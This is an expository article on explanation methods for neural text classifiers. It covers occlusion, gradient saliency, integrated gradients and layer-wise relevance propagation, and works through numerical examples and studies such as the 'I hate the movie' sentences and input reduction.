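# Saliency, layer-wise relevance propagation and agglomerative contextual decomposition as explanations of text classifiers

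## What a local explanation of a text classifier is, and three meanings of robustness

Gradient saliency, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) are methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. On text, they score the words or phrases of the input to indicate which ones drove the prediction. Gradient saliency measures how much a small change in a word changes the output, LRP divides the output among the words, and ACD scores progressively longer phrases. All three had reached natural language processing by 2018. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues objected in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) that these methods take no account of robustness. Researchers use "robustness" for several properties, and a classifier or an explanation can have one without another.

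### From words to a prediction

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews. Since a neural network computes with numbers, it first replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) that represents the word. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words used in similar ways. La Malfa and colleagues trained their embeddings on the sentiment task itself, which groups words typical of positive reviews in one region and words typical of negative reviews in another. A text of *l* words with *d* numbers per word becomes a block of *l* × *d* numbers, which the network uses for the rest of its computation.

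The later layers of the network turn the block into one number per class, the class score, also known as the logit. A final function, the softmax, converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $f_c$ is the score of class *c*, its probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

and the prediction is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest score. An explanation can refer to either number, and the choice matters. Suppose there are two classes and the other one has a score of 0. If the deletion of a word lowers the first score from 8 to 6, the probability barely moves, from 0.9997 to 0.9975. The same drop of 2, from 1 to −1, takes the probability from 0.73 to 0.27 and reverses the prediction.

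The layers between embeddings and class scores come in four main types:

- A fully connected network links every number in one layer to every unit in the next, and takes texts of a fixed length.
- A convolutional network applies the same small filters to each run of neighbouring words and commonly keeps only the largest response of each filter, a step known as max-pooling.
- A recurrent network takes the words in order and updates a running state after each one; in the most common variety, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), gates control how much of the old state survives.
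- A transformer recomputes the vector of each word, layer by layer, as a weighted mixture of the vectors of other words in the text.

Large language models are transformers that generate text, and they have no built-in output for "positive" or "negative". *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses them as classifiers by asking for a label in the prompt. It then takes the probability of each possible label as the next piece of text and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one.

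The forward pass computes class scores from embeddings. A backward pass starts from one class score and runs through the same layers in the opposite direction. The ordinary backward pass, which is also used for training neural networks, computes the derivative of that score with respect to each number in the input. LRP replaces it with a different backward pass.

### The forms of a local explanation

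A local explanation says why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, distinguish it from a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour over all or most inputs. For example, "*not* and *funny* produced the negative verdict on this review" is a local explanation, while "this classifier treats any review with the word *not* as negative" is a global one. Some local explanations identify the training examples that shaped the model's answer. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish these from methods that look for the responsible part of the input. Saliency, LRP and ACD are all methods of this second kind. They are also post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing its training.

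The most common form of explanation is an attribution, which gives a score to each word. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ of real numbers, one for each of the *n* tokens (the words or pieces of words into which the model splits its input).

Single words are often too small a unit. In "not funny", the negative meaning comes from the two words together, and no division of credit between *not* and *funny* expresses that. Other attribution methods therefore score groups of words. A group may be a phrase, as in ACD, or a pair of words or phrases from different parts of the input. Sun describes both word pairs and phrase pairs, and argues that phrases are preferable because a pair of isolated words can capture an interaction and still make little sense to a reader.

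The remaining form of explanation is a subset of the words, without scores, that is claimed to suffice for the prediction. Saha and colleagues describe the rationale, a short excerpt for which the model makes the same prediction as for the whole text. La Malfa and colleagues ask for a subset that is "sufficient to imply the prediction". This is a much stronger requirement, because the prediction must stay the same for all of the many forms the rest of the text may take.

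### Occlusion as a point of reference

The simplest way to score a word is to take it out and see what happens. This is occlusion, and it makes a convenient yardstick for more elaborate methods because its meaning is plain. For word *i* in a text *x*, with class score $f_c$, the occlusion score is

$$f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ without word } i)$$

A word's score is positive if the word supported the class and negative if removing it makes the class more likely. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to language, erasing dimensions of word embeddings, units inside the network, whole words and phrases. They used words with negative scores to diagnose errors, because these are the words that misled the model. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. This set differs from a sufficient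 subset because its words may not be enough to produce the original decision.

Versions of occlusion differ in what they measure and in how they remove a word. Li and colleagues measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label and averaged it over a dataset. Zhang and colleagues measured the fall in the probability of the predicted class, on one text at a time. This suits a local explanation better, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. As Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, "without word *i*" can mean either setting the word's embedding to zero, which leaves a gap, or omitting the word and closing the gap.

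Occlusion can be used without access to the inside of the model, as long as the model can be run again. It requires *n* + 1 forward passes for a text of *n* words, while the gradient requires one forward pass and at most one backward pass. A review with a word missing may also be unlike anything in the training data, and Bastings and Filippova warn that the output can then fall because the input is strange, even if the missing word was unimportant.

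### Sensitivity and contribution

A word's importance to a classifier's output can mean either sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the word changed a little, or contribution, which is how much of the present output is due to the word. For example, a toy model might take two words, whose embeddings are the single numbers *a* and *b*, and compute the class score as 5*a* + *b*. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 3, the score is 3.5. The score is five times as sensitive to the first word as to the second, since the derivatives are 5 and 1, but the first word contributes only 0.5 to the score and the second contributes 3.

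Occlusion measures a word's contribution relative to its absence, while gradient saliency measures sensitivity. LRP and ACD both aim to measure contribution, but in different ways. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) compares LRP with a gradient method and explains that derivatives describe the effect of local variations in the input, while LRP decomposes the total evidence for a class. Part of the difference is that the size of a derivative is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports a class from one that counts against it.

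The terminology is confusing. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, notes that the literature uses attribution, relevance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. Bastings and Filippova reserve "saliency" for contribution, but in the gradient method a word's saliency is the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to the word's embedding, which is a sensitivity. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls sensitivity "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution, although both explain a single prediction and are therefore local explanations in the usual sense.

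### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, an explanation that highlights *superb* in a positive review is plausible, but the network may have relied on the director's name. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because if people could tell how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation.

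Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be faithful on every input, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They prefer degrees of faithfulness, for particular tasks or regions of the input. In practice, researchers rely on erasure tests. Comprehensiveness is high if the model becomes less confident when the highlighted words are deleted. Sufficiency is high if the prediction stays the same when only those words are kept. Sun treats both as specific diagnostic tests, because deletion can produce unnatural text or remove context that the model needed, and because each test examines only one kind of dependence.

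### Three meanings of robustness

**Model robustness** means that the classifier's prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly. It does not involve an explanation. Any claim of model robustness depends on a perturbation set, the set of allowed changes to a word, which must be chosen beforehand. The set might contain a few near-synonyms, or every point within some distance of the word's embedding. A model can be robust for one perturbation set but not for a larger one.

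**Explanation stability** means that the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. If the prediction changes, the explanation should change too. Zhang and colleagues count how often the top-scoring word changes after typing errors, deletions and rewordings, first in all cases and then only in those where the label did not change. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), on cybersecurity classifiers, also measures stability separately from model robustness, because an attack too weak to change the prediction can still change the explanation. Elangovan and Ting (2026, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*) argue from work on chest X-rays that a claim of stability has to name the explanation method or hold across several methods.

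A **robust explanation** is a set of words that, held fixed, guarantees the prediction for every allowed change to the other words. La Malfa and colleagues object that saliency, LRP and ACD are not robust in this sense, because the words they pick out come with no such guarantee. The whole text is always a robust explanation, but a useless one, because it leaves nothing to change. If the prediction stays the same under every allowed change to all the words at once, the empty set is a robust explanation, because no words need to be held fixed.

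An invented review, "Superb acting, moving story, weak ending", shows how far these properties can come apart. Suppose that a very simple classifier gives each word a value, adds the values up and predicts "positive" if the sum is above zero. Three of the words have a value other than zero, and each of those has one allowed replacement:

| Word | Value | Allowed replacement | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|
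| superb | +3.0 | excellent | +2.5 |
| moving | +1.0 | sentimental | −0.6 |
| weak | −2.0 | poor | −3.0 |

The class score is 2.0, so the prediction is positive. Occlusion returns exactly the values in the table, with *superb* highest, and these scores are completely faithful to this classifier. They are also stable, because a replacement never affects the scores of the other words and the first word of the review always keeps the highest score. Model robustness depends on the perturbation set. Any single replacement leaves the class score above zero (the lowest result is 0.4, with *sentimental*), but *sentimental* and *poor* together lower it to −0.6, which makes the prediction negative.

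That double replacement did not touch *superb*, so the top-scoring word is not a robust explanation if several words may change at once. It still does well on both erasure tests, since the prediction is positive with *superb* alone and negative without it. *Moving*, with a third of its score, is a robust explanation by itself. With *moving* fixed, the worst case is *excellent* and *poor*, and the sum is still 0.5. In an additive classifier like this one, the word to hold fixed is the one whose replacement could lower the score most, however much it contributes to the present score.

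Suppose another classifier takes only the largest word value in the same review, as max-pooling does, and predicts "positive" if that value is above 1. *Superb* has a value of 3.0, *moving* 2.9, *excellent* 2.8 and *sentimental* 2.0, and every other word is below 1. No combination of the allowed replacements brings the maximum below 2.8, so the model is robust and the empty set is a robust explanation. But the occlusion scores are unstable. In the original text, *superb* scores 0.1 and every other word scores zero. When *excellent* replaces *superb*, *moving* scores 0.1 and *excellent* scores zero.

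Jacovi and Goldberg identify a working assumption in the field that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Occlusion fails by that standard here, but the verdict seems too harsh. The explanation changed because a different word now determines the maximum, which is what the classifier computed. The scores are misleading for another reason. Each adjective gets at most 0.1, as if neither mattered much, but deleting both would turn the prediction negative. Only a score for the two words as a group would show this.

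## Gradient saliency on three sentences about a hated film

Gradient saliency came to text from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) asked which pixels of a photograph most influenced a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. They computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and displayed its size as a second image, called a saliency map. The bright parts of the map lay on the object often enough to help locate it. Using a network trained only on class labels, the method had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 object-localisation contest, against 29.9% for the winner.

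Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) applied the technique to film reviews in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, using the derivatives to choose sentences for an automatic summary. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* to study how recurrent networks build the meaning of a sentence from its words. They reported that the method failed on one of their three example sentences.

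### From the class score to a saliency score

If the class score were a weighted sum of the numbers in the embeddings, the weights would show how much each number counts. A neural network computes something more complicated, but close to any one input a weighted sum can imitate it. Li and colleagues write $S_c$ for the class score and $e$ for the embedding of the input, and use the first-order Taylor approximation

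$$S_c(e) \approx w(e)^\top e + b, \qquad w(e) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}\bigg|_e$$

The weights $w(e)$ are the derivatives at the actual text. They stay fixed when $e$ changes slightly, and the constant $b$ makes the two sides equal at the actual text. The saliency of dimension $j$ is the absolute value of its derivative, $|w_j(e)|$.

Suppose a text has one word with a two-number embedding, and the network computes $S_c = 3e_1 - 2e_2 + e_1e_2$. At $e = (1, -2)$ the score is 5. The derivatives are $3 + e_2 = 1$ and $-2 + e_1 = -1$, so both dimensions have a saliency of 1, and the linear approximation is $e_1 - e_2 + 2$. At the nearby point (1.1, −1.9) it gives 5.0, while the true score is 5.01. At (0, 0), a common stand-in for a missing word, it gives 2, while the true score is 0. The derivatives predict the effect of small changes to the word's embedding much better than the effect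 of removing the word.

The formula refers to the class score, but the heatmaps in the paper plot the derivative of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. With the usual loss for a softmax classifier, $L = -\log p_c$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e} = -\sum_k p_k\,\frac{\partial (S_c - S_k)}{\partial e}$$

This gradient measures how fast a word changes the score of class *c* relative to the other classes. It shrinks towards zero for every word as $p_c$ approaches one, so a paler heatmap may only mean that the model is more confident. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (Tixier, 2017) avoids this by differentiating the model's output.

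Either version gives one score per dimension, so each word in the sentiment experiment has sixty. Li and colleagues displayed all sixty as a row of coloured cells and left readers to judge the row as a whole. Getting a single number per word requires choosing how to combine the scores. Simonyan and colleagues, working with images, took the largest derivative across a pixel's colour channels. Arras and colleagues summed the squared derivatives of a word's dimensions. Li and colleagues took the average size of the derivatives in a further experiment, on a network that reproduces its input sentence.

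The choice can change the ranking. If one word has derivatives (3, 0, 0) and another has (2, 2, 2), the first ranks higher by largest value, but the second ranks higher by average or sum of squares. The square root of the sum of squares has the clearest meaning of these. It is the length of the gradient vector, which is the fastest rate at which the score can change when the embedding moves in any direction.

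All these versions discard the sign of the derivative. Arras and colleagues found that the word *ride* in a newsgroup post about space had a strongly negative LRP score for classes other than motorcycles, while the squared gradient mildly highlighted it as if it supported them. Keeping the sign would not solve the problem. In the small example above, $e_2$ is negative and the derivative with respect to it is −1. Setting $e_2$ to zero would lower the score from 5 to 3, so the second dimension supports the class even though its derivative is negative.

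### The three sentences

Li and colleagues trained their models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews. It has sentiment labels for whole sentences and for the phrases and words within them, 215,154 phrases in all. The task comes in a fine version with five classes, from very negative to very positive, and a coarse version with two. They compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. Word embeddings and hidden states had 60 dimensions. The accuracies on whole sentences were:

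| Model | Five classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| LSTM | 46.9% | 87.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8% | 87.8% |

All three example sentences contain *hate*, which makes each one clearly negative. On "I hate the movie", every model assigned *hate* a high saliency. The LSTM's heatmap was more concentrated on that word than the simple recurrent network's, and the bidirectional LSTM assigned almost no saliency to any other word.

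All three models correctly classified the longer version, "I hate the movie that I saw last night". The word *hate* still stood out, even though seven or eight more steps of computation followed it. In the simple recurrent model, words unrelated to sentiment also had high saliency.

The problematic sentence was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simple recurrent model correctly classified it as very negative, but the saliency fell on "the plot is interesting", with none on the first clause. The LSTM heatmap emphasised the first clause, and the bidirectional LSTM heatmap emphasised both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting".

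Li and colleagues first considered a vanishing gradient, in which derivatives shrink as the backward pass returns to the early words. They doubted this explanation because the correct classification suggested that the model had used the first clause. They then tested "though the plot is interesting" alone, and the model classified it as positive with high confidence. Adding the first clause had therefore changed the classification from positive to very negative, even though the words in that clause had almost no saliency. They concluded that first derivatives may only roughly approximate each word's contribution, and may not suffice where the model is highly nonlinear.

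That explanation is sound, but it does not rule out a vanishing gradient, because a network can pass information forwards even when the derivatives passed back through it are tiny. The simple recurrent model passes its state through the tanh function, which levels off for large inputs. A tanh unit with an input of 3 outputs 0.995, close to its maximum of 1, and has a derivative of only about 0.01. If *hate* pushed units to that level, the later steps would receive a strong signal, but the derivative with respect to *hate* would be close to zero. Li and colleagues did not check whether this happened.

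The heatmap may have been accurate as a measure of sensitivity, since a small change to *interesting* could well have moved the output more than a small change to *hate*. The mistake is to read it as a measure of contribution, which is how Li and colleagues introduced it. In their later work on erasure, they criticised the method for the "overly strong assumption" that the score is a linear combination of the input features. The Taylor approximation does not require this to hold for the whole network. The assumption is needed only when someone uses the derivatives to divide up the score.

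Li and colleagues compare heatmaps and attribute the success of LSTMs to a sharper focus on important words. The third sentence also weakens this broader conclusion, because the comparison works only if saliency shows which words the simple recurrent model relied on, and on that sentence it did not. Three hand-picked sentences cannot establish how often saliency fails in this way.

### Restoring the sign: gradient × input

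Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the number it refers to. The score of word *i* is the sum of these products over its dimensions:

$$R_i = \sum_j e_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e_{ij}}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, explain the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. It therefore approximates occlusion with less computation, and like occlusion it can be positive or negative. Because the products are estimated contributions, they can be added across a word's dimensions to give a score for the word, as *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) does.

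In the small example, the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and −1 × −2 = 2, so both dimensions correctly count as support. Their sum is 3, but setting the word's embedding to zero lowers the score by 5. The estimate is exact only when the score is linear in the embeddings.

Multiplying the gradient by the input does not solve the problem of saturation, where the output has levelled off and small changes to the input no longer affect it. The derivative there is zero, so the product is zero however large the embedding is. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the input is responsible for the whole output of 1, but the derivative is zero.

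Saturation also occurs in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) dimmed images towards black and recorded a large image classifier's output at each brightness. For most images, the output had already levelled off at a fifth of full brightness. The class scores before the softmax levelled off too, so the cause isn't just that the softmax keeps probabilities below one, and using class scores instead doesn't avoid the problem. For LSTMs, Shrikumar and colleagues point to the gates, whose functions have almost no slope at high or low inputs, even when those inputs matter a great deal.

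### Getting past saturation: integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which averages the derivative over a whole range of inputs. The method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of any signal. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, averages the derivative of the output *F* along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered in each dimension:

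$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

For the function that levels off at 1, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the correct total. In the two-number example, the average derivatives are 2 and −1.5, and the attributions are 2 and 3. They add up to 5, the full difference between the score of the word and the score of the zero vector. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that this always holds, and call the property completeness:

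$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Integrated gradients can identify contributions that occlusion misses. In an example from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one doesn't change the output, and both derivatives are zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 0.5 to each input.

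For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a word with no importance, but they concede that it is not a valid input. The intermediate points on the path are not valid inputs either, since no word has half the embedding of *hate*. In practice, a sum over many steps approximates the integral. Each step needs its own gradient, and completeness can be used to check whether the steps are fine enough.

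For a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, the method gave high scores to sensible triggers, such as "how many" for a number. It also exposed an accidental trigger, the word *charles*, which the network used as evidence of a yes/no question.

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the words. The classifier described earlier uses only the largest word value in a review, where *superb* had 3.0 and *moving* 2.9. *Superb* has the larger value all along the straight path from zero, so it gets the entire 3.0 and *moving* gets nothing, although *moving* by itself would have produced almost the same score. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Their method gives all the credit to one input, while the Shapley–Shubik method, an alternative from economics, splits it equally. They call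 the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

They also offered a proof that integrated gradients is the only method of its class that treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four new sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies. A reader who accepts none of these sets has no reason to regard the method's scores as uniquely correct.

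Under the criterion in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, the scores of any group of inputs must add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. The paper proves that occlusion and both repairs can meet this criterion for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

Li and colleagues did not try gradient × input or integrated gradients on the sentence about the interesting plot. If the derivatives at *hate* were close to zero, gradient × input would probably have given the word a score close to zero too. Completeness would have required the integrated gradients scores to sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the sentence and the zero baseline, but it would not have guaranteed that the first clause received the credit.

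### Removing the words that score lowest

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested explanations by removing low-scoring words, whereas most tests focus on high-scoring ones. If a score reflects importance, removing the least important words should leave the important ones behind. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring word and computes new scores for the shortened text, for as long as the prediction stays the same. The scores were gradient × input for the probability of the predicted answer, not the size of the gradient. They report that testing every deletion directly selected the same words, so inaccurate gradient estimates do not explain the results.

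They used three tasks with two-part inputs and shortened only one part. In SQuAD, a model answers a question from a paragraph, and they shortened the question. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it, and they shortened the second sentence. In VQA, a model answers a question about an image, and they shortened the question. By searching over several orders of deletion, they cut the average length to 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to the single word *did*. The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

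Feng and colleagues then asked crowd workers to do the same tasks on 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. The last column of the table gives the workers' accuracy on reduced texts after the researchers retrained the models, as described below.

| Task | Full text | Reduced text | Reduced text, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
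| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

Human accuracy dropped sharply on everything except neutral pairs, where it was already low. When workers chose between a reduced text and one cut at random to the same length, they split almost evenly. Feng and colleagues got similar reductions on sentiment analysis, which has only one input.

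Much of the fault lies in the model. One SQuAD question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", about a paragraph that names the training grounds of both teams. The lowest-scoring word was *Broncos*. Without it, a person cannot tell which team the question is about, but the model gave the same answer with no less confidence. So the low score correctly showed that the model was not using the word that makes the question answerable. Feng and colleagues attribute such behaviour to overconfidence, which arises because ordinary training never teaches a model to assign low confidence to inputs that make no sense.

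They tested this diagnosis by training the models further, rewarding uncertainty on reduced texts and accuracy on normal ones. Accuracy on normal texts barely changed, while the average length after reduction rose to 4.97 words on SQuAD, 2.20 on SNLI and 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". Since the explanation method stayed the same, the improvement must come from the models. Retraining on randomly shortened texts did not produce this improvement.

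The explanation method also has its own fault, which shows when the scores change from one deletion to the next. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, *advertisement* was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, although only one low-scoring word had been deleted in between and the answer had not changed. These scores came from occlusion, so the problem is not specific to gradients. Each score measures the effect of one word while all the others are in place, so several low scores do not show that those words can all be removed together.

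## Layer-wise relevance propagation on a topic classifier and a sentiment network

Integrated gradients produces scores with a known total, but each explanation requires many gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is designed to produce scores that add up to the class score itself, using a single backward pass. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for image classifiers. The method divides the class score among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, and so on down to the input. Each share is called a relevance, and it is positive for evidence supporting the class and negative for evidence against it.

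The central requirement is conservation, which means that the relevances in every layer add up to the class score:

$$f_c(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

In layer-wise relevance propagation, neuron *j* sends a message $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ to each neuron *i* that fed into it, and these messages must add up to *j*'s own relevance, $R_j$. The relevance of neuron *i* is the sum of the messages it receives.

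Bach and colleagues define LRP by these constraints, which many formulas satisfy. They give the example of a linear classifier whose score is divided among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each term. If the terms are 3 and −1, the score is 2 and the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to the score, but the second input counts as support even though it lowered the score. Whether an explanation is sensible therefore also depends on the rule for dividing relevance.

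### The basic rule and a worked example

In the forward pass, neuron *j* multiplies each incoming activation $x_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds the results and a constant bias $b_j$, and applies an activation function *g*:

$$z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j)$$

The basic rule divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to the terms of this sum:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

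If an input's term and the sum have opposite signs, the input receives relevance of the opposite sign to $R_j$. For the linear classifier above, the rule gives relevances of 3 and −1.

For a network with a hidden layer, take the inputs $x = (1, 2)$ and no biases. The activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

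$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 0, \qquad f = 2h_1 - h_2 = 6$$

The output starts with a relevance of 6. Its two terms are 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × 0 = 0, so $h_1$ receives 6 and $h_2$ receives nothing. The terms of $h_1$ are 1 and 2, so $x_1$ receives a third of its relevance, which is 2, and $x_2$ receives two thirds, which is 4. The relevances of the inputs add up to the output's relevance of 6.

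The gradient is 2 for both inputs, because a small increase in either one raises $h_1$ by the same amount and leaves $h_2$ at zero. Gradient saliency therefore ranks the inputs equally, while LRP assigns twice as much relevance to the second because it contributed twice as much to the sum.

### Why basic LRP equals gradient × input in a ReLU network

If each derivative in the example is multiplied by its input, the results are 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4, the same as the LRP scores. To see why, let $c_j = R_j / x_j$ be the relevance of a neuron per unit of its activation. An active ReLU unit outputs exactly what it receives, so $x_j = z_j$, and the basic rule becomes

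$$R_i = \sum_j x_i w_{ij}\,\frac{R_j}{z_j} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j$$

where the sums run over the active units. The chain rule gives the same formula for the derivatives of a ReLU network. At the output, $c$ equals 1, which is also the derivative of the output with respect to itself. The two calculations therefore agree at every layer, and the relevance of an input is its value times its derivative. Inactive units make no difference, because they pass back neither relevance nor gradient.

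Shrikumar and colleagues made this argument for piecewise linear activation functions in general. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) repeats the result for text models, provided that every nonlinearity before the class score is a ReLU. In such a network, LRP also has the saturation problem of gradient × input. For the function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, LRP assigns all the relevance to the output bias and none to the input.

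The methods differ for other activation functions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that LRP is equivalent to gradient × input with each activation function's slope replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a tanh unit with an input of 3, the slope is about 0.01 but the ratio is 0.33. If saturated units like this one made the gradient for *hate* small in Li and colleagues' sentence about the interesting plot, LRP would have passed back over thirty times as much through each of them as the gradient did.

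### Biases, small denominators and the ε-rule

Without biases, the basic rule conserves relevance exactly. With a bias, the messages from neuron *j* add up to

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

Suppose a neuron has two terms, 3 and 1, and a relevance equal to its activation. With a bias of 2, the activation is 6, the inputs receive 3 and 1, and the bias absorbs the other 2. With a bias of −2, the activation is 2, but the inputs still receive 3 and 1, so the total relevance doubles from 2 to 4 as it passes to the inputs. The messages match gradient × input in both cases because the denominator includes the bias. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the input relevances add up to the class score only if all biases are zero. Programmers can therefore check their code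 by setting the biases to zero and comparing the sum of the input relevances with the class score.

The basic rule also becomes unstable when the terms nearly cancel. If they are 5 and −4.9, their sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into messages of 50 and −49. To prevent this, Bach and colleagues add a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

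where the sign of zero counts as positive. With ε = 0.1, the messages shrink to 25 and −24.5. They now add up to 0.5, so half the relevance has disappeared. A larger ε absorbs more, and a very large one absorbs nearly everything. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses the relatively large value of 0.1 to damp neurons with small sums and obtain smoother scores.

One way to recover the missing relevance is to divide the bias and the stabiliser equally among the neuron's inputs. This restores exact conservation, but the extra shares don't depend on what each input contributed. Even an input of zero would get a share, whereas the ε-rule never gives it any relevance. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) criticises the ε-rule for ignoring zero inputs, because a zero can carry information in some kinds of data. In text, however, an embedding of zeros usually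 stands for a missing word, which it would be odd to credit with part of the score.

The backward pass ends with one relevance for each number in each word's embedding. For the word at position *t*, with *D* dimensions, the word's relevance is their sum:

$$R(w_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} R_{i,t}$$

As with gradient × input, opposing dimensions can cancel, so a word with relevances of 4 and −3 gets 1.

### The topic classifier

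In 2016 Arras and colleagues became the first to apply LRP to natural language processing. They trained a convolutional network on 11,314 posts from the 20Newsgroups collection to assign each post to one of twenty discussion groups, and tested it on another 7,532. The network had 800 filters, each covering two consecutive words, followed by ReLU, max-pooling over the whole text and a fully connected layer. Its 300-dimensional word embeddings were pretrained on other text and kept fixed. The network was 80.19% accurate, compared with 83.0% for the best published result they knew of.

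They used an ε of 0.01 and spread the bias and the stabiliser equally over the inputs. At the max-pooling layer, all the relevance of a filter goes to the position with the largest response. A word pair that produced almost the same response receives no relevance from that filter, just as *moving* received none next to *superb* in the classifier that takes the maximum.

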